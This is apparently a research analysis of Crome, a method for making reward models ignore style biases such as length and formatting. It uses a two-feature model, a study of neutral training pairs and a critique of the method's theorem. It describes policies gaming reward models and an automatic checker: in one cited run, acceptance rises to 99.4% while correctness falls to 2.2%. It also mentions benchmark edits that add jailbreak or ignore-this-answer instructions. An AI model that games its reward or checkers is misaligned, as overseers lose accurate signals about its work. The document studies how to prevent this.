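GPT-4 models judged both the AlpacaEval answers and the best-of-N comparisons for Crome. If a judge and a reward model both score the same feature too highly, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved. This is a risk here because GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train all the reward models in these comparisons. Crome's training data also includes answers that Gemini rewrote to be clearer or more complete, and an AI judge may score those qualities more highly than users would.

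Controlling for length removes one shared bias but does not correct for others, such as formatting or a confident tone. For the best-of-N comparisons on RewardBench prompts, Srivastava and colleagues report neither a length control nor the lengths of the selected answers, so longer answers could account for some of Crome's two-to-one lead.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues dealt with this more carefully by training many policies with different settings and comparing the scores of those whose answers had similar lengths. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. Eight students also rated answers to 60 prompts, and they preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The published tests of Crome's policies include no human ratings, although GSM8K provides an objective check on mathematics.

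### Nobody has tested Crome in full reinforcement learning

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the starting policy already produces, and three rounds of DPO give the policy limited time to find new ones. Reinforcement learning can continue for thousands of updates. *ODIN* includes reinforcement learning runs with two algorithms and a 7-billion-parameter policy, and training with its reward model led to better scores than training with an ordinary one at most answer lengths. Srivastava and colleagues report no reinforcement learning runs for Crome.

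Reinforcement learning can quickly teach a policy to exploit an automatic checker. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training on just 320 sampled answers raised the share that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds followed this pattern. Anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would have thought the training had succeeded. This checker was unusually easy to exploit, though, because 56% of the answers it accepted were wrong even before training.

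Best-of-N results don't directly predict how reinforcement learning will behave. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, and that it reached a higher peak gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, and finds that a length correction does not prevent it.

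A four-arm best-of-N test would be an easy first step because it requires no policy training. Srivastava and colleagues have already trained the quality-only reward model and sampled up to 32 answers per prompt, so they would only need to train a neutral-only reward model before ranking the same answers in all four arms. Running the test on GSM8K with a much larger N would show whether accuracy eventually falls, and whether it falls later when the reward model was trained on both kinds of pair.

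## Why might the two kinds of pair complement each other?

Each kind of pair penalises a shortcut that the other allows. A rewrite that improves an answer's content often changes its style too, so a reward model can fit quality-changing pairs by rewarding style. It can fit neutral pairs by giving every answer the same score. Training on both should rule out both shortcuts, provided the neutral pairs compare answers that address the prompt. Crome's main neutral pairs (IQN) compare off-topic answers, so a model could fit them and still reward style in answers that address the prompt.

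### A model with two features

Let c be the quality of an answer and s the amount of style in it, such as length and formatting. Suppose the reward model computes

score = a × c + b × s

A good reward model has a positive a and a b of zero. Suppose a rewrite raises c by 1 and also raises s by 0.5, because a fuller explanation is longer. The rewrite then scores a + 0.5b higher than the original. Training on quality-changing pairs constrains only this sum, so these pairs cannot distinguish the four models below.

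| a | b | Lead of the improved rewrite | Plain good answer (c = 1, s = 0) | Polished bad answer (c = 0, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

All four models rank every quality-changing pair correctly and have the same loss. But the one with a = 0.2 and b = 1.6 scores a polished bad answer 1.4 points above a plain good one.

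Training can reach either of these models, depending on where it starts. Each quality-changing pair raises a twice as fast as b, because a contributes twice as much to the lead. From a = b = 0, training passes through a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, where the model ranks the plain good answer first. But Crome also trains on ordinary preferences, which often favour style. If those preferences have already moved the model to a = 0 and b = 1.5, the quality-changing pairs move it to a = 0.2 and b = 1.6, so the style bonus grows slightly. More training would eventually lift a above b, but only once the lead on each pair reached 4.5 points. The model would then give the better answer in each pair a 99% probability, leaving little loss to drive further learning.

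An ideal neutral pair has two answers with the same c and different s, so its tie loss depends only on b and is lowest at b = 0. A model with a = b = 0, which gives every answer the same score, fits all such pairs perfectly. It also meets Yang and colleagues' condition for a robust reward model, that the reward should not respond to attributes that don't affect quality. That condition is necessary, but meeting it does not ensure that the model scores better answers higher. Wu and colleagues likewise describe their work on stable scores as complementary to studies of sensitivity, which check whether scores change when the meaning does.

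Training on both kinds of pair removes the two bad solutions. The quality-changing pairs keep increasing a, and the neutral pairs pull b towards zero. With equal numbers of each kind and a style gap of 1 in the neutral pairs, the best b is 0.46 when a is 1, 0.22 when a is 2 and 0.09 when a is 3. The style bonus never quite disappears, because style still helps a little on the quality-changing pairs, but the bonus soon becomes too small to outweigh quality.

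### Rewrites do carry style along

The argument depends on the drag of 0.5, and Srivastava and colleagues assume something similar in Crome's design. They divide spurious attributes into those that a rewrite can leave alone and those that change whenever the content does, such as length, which changes with clarity. They consider the two groups very hard to separate, and give this as a reason for adding neutral pairs.

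The drag is easy to see in their global-warming example. These are word counts of the answers they published:

| Attribute changed | Rejected answer (64 words), after improvement | Preferred answer (135 words), after damage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 123 |
| Completeness | 107 | 55 |
| Clarity | 90 | 100 |
| Format | 69 | 132 |
| Conciseness | 55 (failed the check) | 218 |

In eight of the nine pairs that passed the check, the better answer is longer, so a model that simply preferred longer answers would get those eight right. Rewriting in both directions cancels the mannerisms that Gemini leaves in every rewrite, but it doesn't cancel this length difference. Improving an answer usually adds words and damaging it usually removes them, so the better answer is usually longer in both cases.

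The exception is conciseness, where the padded answer is the worse one. Such pairs limit how large b, the weight on style, can be. If style falls by 0.5 when quality rises by 1, the better answer leads by a − 0.5b, which is −0.6 for the model with a = 0.2 and b = 1.6. A model can rank both sorts of pair correctly only if b is less than twice a. A model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 meets this condition but still scores the polished bad answer higher. A varied list of attributes therefore rules out some bad solutions but not all of them.

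Crome's filter probably narrows the style gap between better and worse answers further. It drops quality-changing pairs that the baseline model already ranks correctly with more than 80% confidence (a lead of more than 1.39 points). For a baseline with a = 0 and b = 1.5, this removes the pairs in which the better answer has much more style and keeps all those in which the worse answer has more. The quality-only model may therefore have learned less about style from its rewrites than the unfiltered pairs would suggest, which would help explain its good score on reWordBench.

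Crome reuses the rewrites in IQN pairs, which counters the remaining drag. Under an unrelated prompt, the original and improved answers both have c = 0, but the improved answer has 0.5 more style. The tie loss pushes 0.5b towards zero, so in this model the remedy works as Srivastava and colleagues intend.

### Needing both does not mean a positive interaction

A neutral-only arm would also train on the original preferences, so it would not learn to give every response the same score. If those preferences teach the reward model something about quality, it still works after the style bonus is removed. Quality-changing pairs matter most for attributes that rarely differ between the two responses in the original pairs. This fits Crome's much smaller Safety lead over RRM with the Skywork data.

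The two-feature model does not predict the sign of the interaction, even for an attribute that the original preferences don't teach at all. The table shows how often a reward model prefers a plain good answer to a polished bad one, so a reward model that scores them equally performs at chance.

| Style bonus learned from the original preferences | Baseline | Neutral only | Quality only | Both | Interaction |
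|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (b = 1.5) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | +50 |
| Weak (b = 0.2) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | −50 |

With a strong bonus, the quality-only model ends at a = 0.2 and b = 1.6, as before, and only the combination succeeds. With a weak bonus, it ends at a = 0.72 and b = 0.56, which is good enough, so the neutral pairs aren't needed. The negative interaction estimated earlier for reWordBench looks more like the weak case. Real benchmarks mix many attributes and biases of different strengths, so their interactions should be much smaller than these.

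### The relevance loophole in IQN

The earlier example with a relevance factor showed that a style bonus limited to relevant answers fits every IQN pair. To check whether it also fits the quality-changing pairs, let ρ be that factor (1 for a relevant answer, 0 for an off-topic one) and split the bonus in two:

score = ρ × (a × c + b₁ × s) + b₀ × s

Here b₀ is a bonus for style under any prompt, and b₁ is an extra style bonus that only relevant answers receive. The scores of two off-topic answers differ only through b₀, so IQN pairs push b₀ to zero and do not affect b₁. In a quality-changing pair, the better answer leads by a + 0.5 × (b₀ + b₁). A model with a = 0.2, b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1.6 therefore fits every IQN pair and every quality-changing pair, but still scores a polished bad answer 1.4 points above a plain good one. In principle, Crome's combination of pairs could still allow the failure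 that neutral pairs are meant to prevent.

Reward models respond strongly to whether an answer is relevant to its prompt, which is the signal they would need to turn a style bonus on and off. *Poolwise* (2026) compares the scores of answers under their own prompts, other answers' prompts and a generic prompt. Whether an answer is paired with its own prompt has the largest effect on its score, 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which answer is being scored. These results do not show that reward models use relevance to control a style bonus.

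IQN may also help among relevant answers, even though its labels don't require it. The original preferences and the quality-changing pairs depend on the sum of b₀ and b₁, so training on them raises both. If each has reached 0.8 and IQN pairs then remove b₀, the bonus for relevant answers falls from 1.6 to 0.8. If the original preferences favour style, further training on them could rebuild the bonus through b₁, but Crome uses each pair only once, which leaves little time for that.

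The closest published test suggests that some of this transfer happens. In the planted-phrase experiment by Liu and colleagues, all the candidate answers were written for their prompts, so it measured the bonus among relevant answers. That bonus was smaller under RRM than under the ordinary reward model, even though RRM's labels permit it. But a fixed phrase is easy to recognise without reading the prompt, so most of its bonus was probably in b₀. Formatting that suits only some requests may transfer less well.

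IQN labels also treat quality and style the same way. Under an unrelated prompt, a true statement ties with a false one, just as a long answer ties with a short one. The method works to the extent that a reward model can detect style from the answer alone but needs the prompt to assess quality. That is plausible for length and completeness, but less so for grammar or factual accuracy, which a model can often assess without the prompt. For these attributes, training needs quality-changing pairs to keep the model sensitive to them when the answer is relevant to the prompt.

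A reward model cannot learn which answer is better just by learning to check relevance. Lu and colleagues found that their component for reconstructing prompts was good at detecting restyled copies, but its accuracy at distinguishing the preferred answer from the rejected one stayed close to 50%, however much data they used. Both answers fit the prompt, so measuring fit gives almost no information about which is better.

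### CAN closes the loophole but depends on the rewriting

In a CAN pair, both answers address the prompt and should have the same content, so their rewards differ by (b₀ + b₁) × style gap. The tie loss pushes the whole style bonus for relevant answers towards zero, and making the bonus conditional on relevance no longer helps.

This holds only if the rewrite really matches the better answer's content. Suppose it falls short by 0.2, and the better answer also has 1 more unit of style. The tie loss is then lowest when

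0.2 × a + b₀ + b₁ = 0

With a = 1, the best style bonus is −0.2, so the reward model learns to penalise polish. If the two answers have the same style, the model can fit the tie only by reducing a, which makes it less sensitive to quality.

A mathematics rewrite that leaves the original error in place is worse, because the full difference in quality remains. Suppose that one in ten pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is wrongly labelled a tie. A model then fits the labels best by giving the correct solution a 95% chance of winning, a lead of 2.9 points. The correct solution still ranks higher, but the limited margin makes it easier for another bias to reverse the ranking. This may partly explain why adding CAN pairs lowered accuracy on Reasoning.

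CAN also cannot teach the model to ignore style that changes with content, a limit Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. The rewritten answer has to become longer to match a fuller one, so most of the length difference disappears and the tie gives little information about length. IQN pairs keep the length difference, but only between off-topic answers.

| Neutral pair | What a perfect fit requires | Style bonus that can remain |
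|---|---|---|
| IQN | b₀ = 0 | Any bonus that only relevant answers receive |
| CAN, with accurate rewriting | b₀ + b₁ = 0 | A bonus for features that change with content, such as length |
| A relevant answer and a padded or reformatted copy | b₀ + b₁ = 0 | A bonus for features that the copy leaves unchanged |

A padded copy would test length directly, but someone would have to choose the spurious features beforehand, which Crome is designed to avoid.

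A second form of CAN starts from a damaged answer. A language model restores the damaged attribute while keeping the rest of the text, and the restored version is paired with the original as a tie. If the restoration succeeds, the two differ only in what the rewriting changed by accident. Earlier work on measuring bias in reward models found that these accidental changes are common and include a more formal tone and missing HTML tags. The quality-changing pairs introduce such changes under the real prompt, and the ties would correct for them there.

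### A hypothesis about the opposite rankings

The loophole might explain why IQN did best of the Crome versions on RewardBench and worst on reWordBench, while CAN did best on reWordBench. Training on tied pairs of off-topic answers seems to help on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section. But reWordBench edits answers that are already relevant, so a style bonus limited to relevant answers would hurt scores there. Unlike IQN pairs, CAN pairs penalise that bonus.

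But most reWordBench edits apply to both answers alike. Wu and colleagues rely on this, since putting quotation marks around both answers should affect their scores equally. In the two-feature model, an equal change in s cancels out whatever the value of b. The 23 edits in Srivastava and colleagues' reconstruction fall into three groups:

- **Opposite changes to the two answers (3 edits).** These swap the answer formats in mathematics, label good code as bad and bad code as good, or append each code sample to the other.
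- **Changes to the prompt alone (8 edits).** Four add jailbreak instructions, two encode the prompt in a simple cipher, and two insert the better answer with an instruction to ignore it.
- **The same kind of change to both answers (12 edits).** Some of these, such as paraphrasing and random typos, may still affect one answer more than the other.

The loophole directly explains only failures in the first group and some in the third. The second group suggests another explanation. IQN trains the reward model to score two answers alike when the prompt matches neither, and the model may treat an encoded prompt that way. If ρ fell from 1 to 0.1, a 1-point lead would shrink to 0.1 points, and small errors could reverse the ranking. If this explanation is right, the same dependence on the prompt that helps on Chat-Hard hurts when the prompt is hard to read.

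Reporting each arm's results by edit would help tell the explanations apart. If the loophole matters, CAN's gain should be largest on edits that change the two answers differently. If unreadable prompts matter, the IQN version should fall behind the quality-only model mainly on the eight prompt edits. The IQN deficit could be chance, though, so the second explanation may not be needed.

A more direct test would measure b₀ and b₁ by scoring plain and polished versions of the same answers under their own prompts and under unrelated ones. The difference in score between the two versions is b₀ under unrelated prompts and b₀ + b₁ under their own. If the loophole is real, the IQN model should show almost no difference under unrelated prompts and a clear one under the answers' own prompts, while the CAN model should show little under either. The test would need no new training if Srivastava and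 colleagues still have the models from the ablation.

To test whether inaccurate rewriting causes CAN's loss on Reasoning, researchers could train another version on ties between relevant answers and copies altered by fixed rules, such as adding a greeting or removing bold type. These ties would still train the model to ignore the altered features in relevant answers, and the edits would rarely affect correctness. If this version kept CAN's gain on reWordBench without the loss on Reasoning, inaccurate rewriting would be the likely cause.

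### Crome's theorem

The theorem in Srivastava and colleagues' June 2025 preprint assumes k quality attributes and ℓ spurious ones, each equal to +1 or −1. The true reward is a weighted sum of the quality attributes and their pairwise products, with most weights equal to zero. The learned reward can also include the spurious attributes and any pairwise products that involve them. With 5 quality attributes and 100 spurious ones, the learned reward has 5,565 possible terms, of which only 15 involve quality alone.

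An ideal quality-changing pair flips one quality attribute and, assuming style does not depend on content, changes nothing else. Every term made only of spurious attributes then has the same value in both answers and cancels when they are compared. In the example, this removes 5,050 terms and leaves 515.

The weights then come from a sparse regression. Among all sets of weights that reproduce the reward differences exactly, it chooses the set with the smallest total absolute size, so a term that never helps gets a weight of zero. The theorem bounds the error in the learned weights by a constant times

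T × [4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)]

where m is the number of pairs and T is the total absolute size of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, so twice as many pairs keep that part of the bound the same. If the true reward has few enough non-zero weights, the error is zero.

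The theorem's guarantee is weak for the small number of attributes Crome uses. The proof allows the error bound to leave out fewer than k/80 weights, where k is the number of quality attributes, so the theorem guarantees zero error with even one non-zero weight only if there are more than 80 quality attributes. With the five that Gemini lists for each prompt, the bound is at least 4.5 times the total size of the true weights, which is larger than the error from setting every learned weight to zero.

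The proof also appears to have a gap. It treats the average square of each term's difference as close to 1, but a given quality attribute flips in only one pair in k, so the average square is 4/k. Rescaling the terms would correct this but would undo the low correlations the proof depends on. For example, the correlation between a quality attribute and its product with a spurious one would equal the spurious attribute's average value, which is 0.8 if that attribute is present in 90% of answers. The conclusion might still hold under other conditions.

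Even if the theorem is correct, it gives no reason to add neutral pairs, because the quality-changing pairs already recover the true reward. In the same preprint, Srivastava and colleagues base their case for neutral pairs on the opposite assumption, that some style does change with content.

The regression might still ignore style if style changed only slightly with quality. In the two-feature model, if style moved by 0.5 for each unit of quality, minimising |a| + |b| subject to a + 0.5b = 1 would still give a = 1 and b = 0. If style moved by 2 for each unit of quality, the condition would become a + 2b = 1, and the solution would be a = 0 and b = 0.5, which rewards style alone.

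Crome's actual training has weaker protection than this. Its labels show which answer is better but not by how much, and its loss doesn't penalize large weights. It also includes the original preferences, with whatever style bias they contain. If rewrites left style completely unchanged, the quality-changing pairs would neither raise nor lower b, and the model could keep a bonus it learned from the original preferences. Neutral pairs could therefore be useful even when the theorem's assumption about style holds.

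The ICLR version drops the theorem but keeps a remark about error after the loss function. According to the remark, the error is zero at best and grows in proportion to the number of quality attributes at worst, whereas with ordinary preference data it could grow with the square of that number. Without the theorem, a reader cannot tell which error this is or when the remark applies. Srivastava and colleagues now leave formal guarantees that a reward model will ignore spurious attributes to future work.
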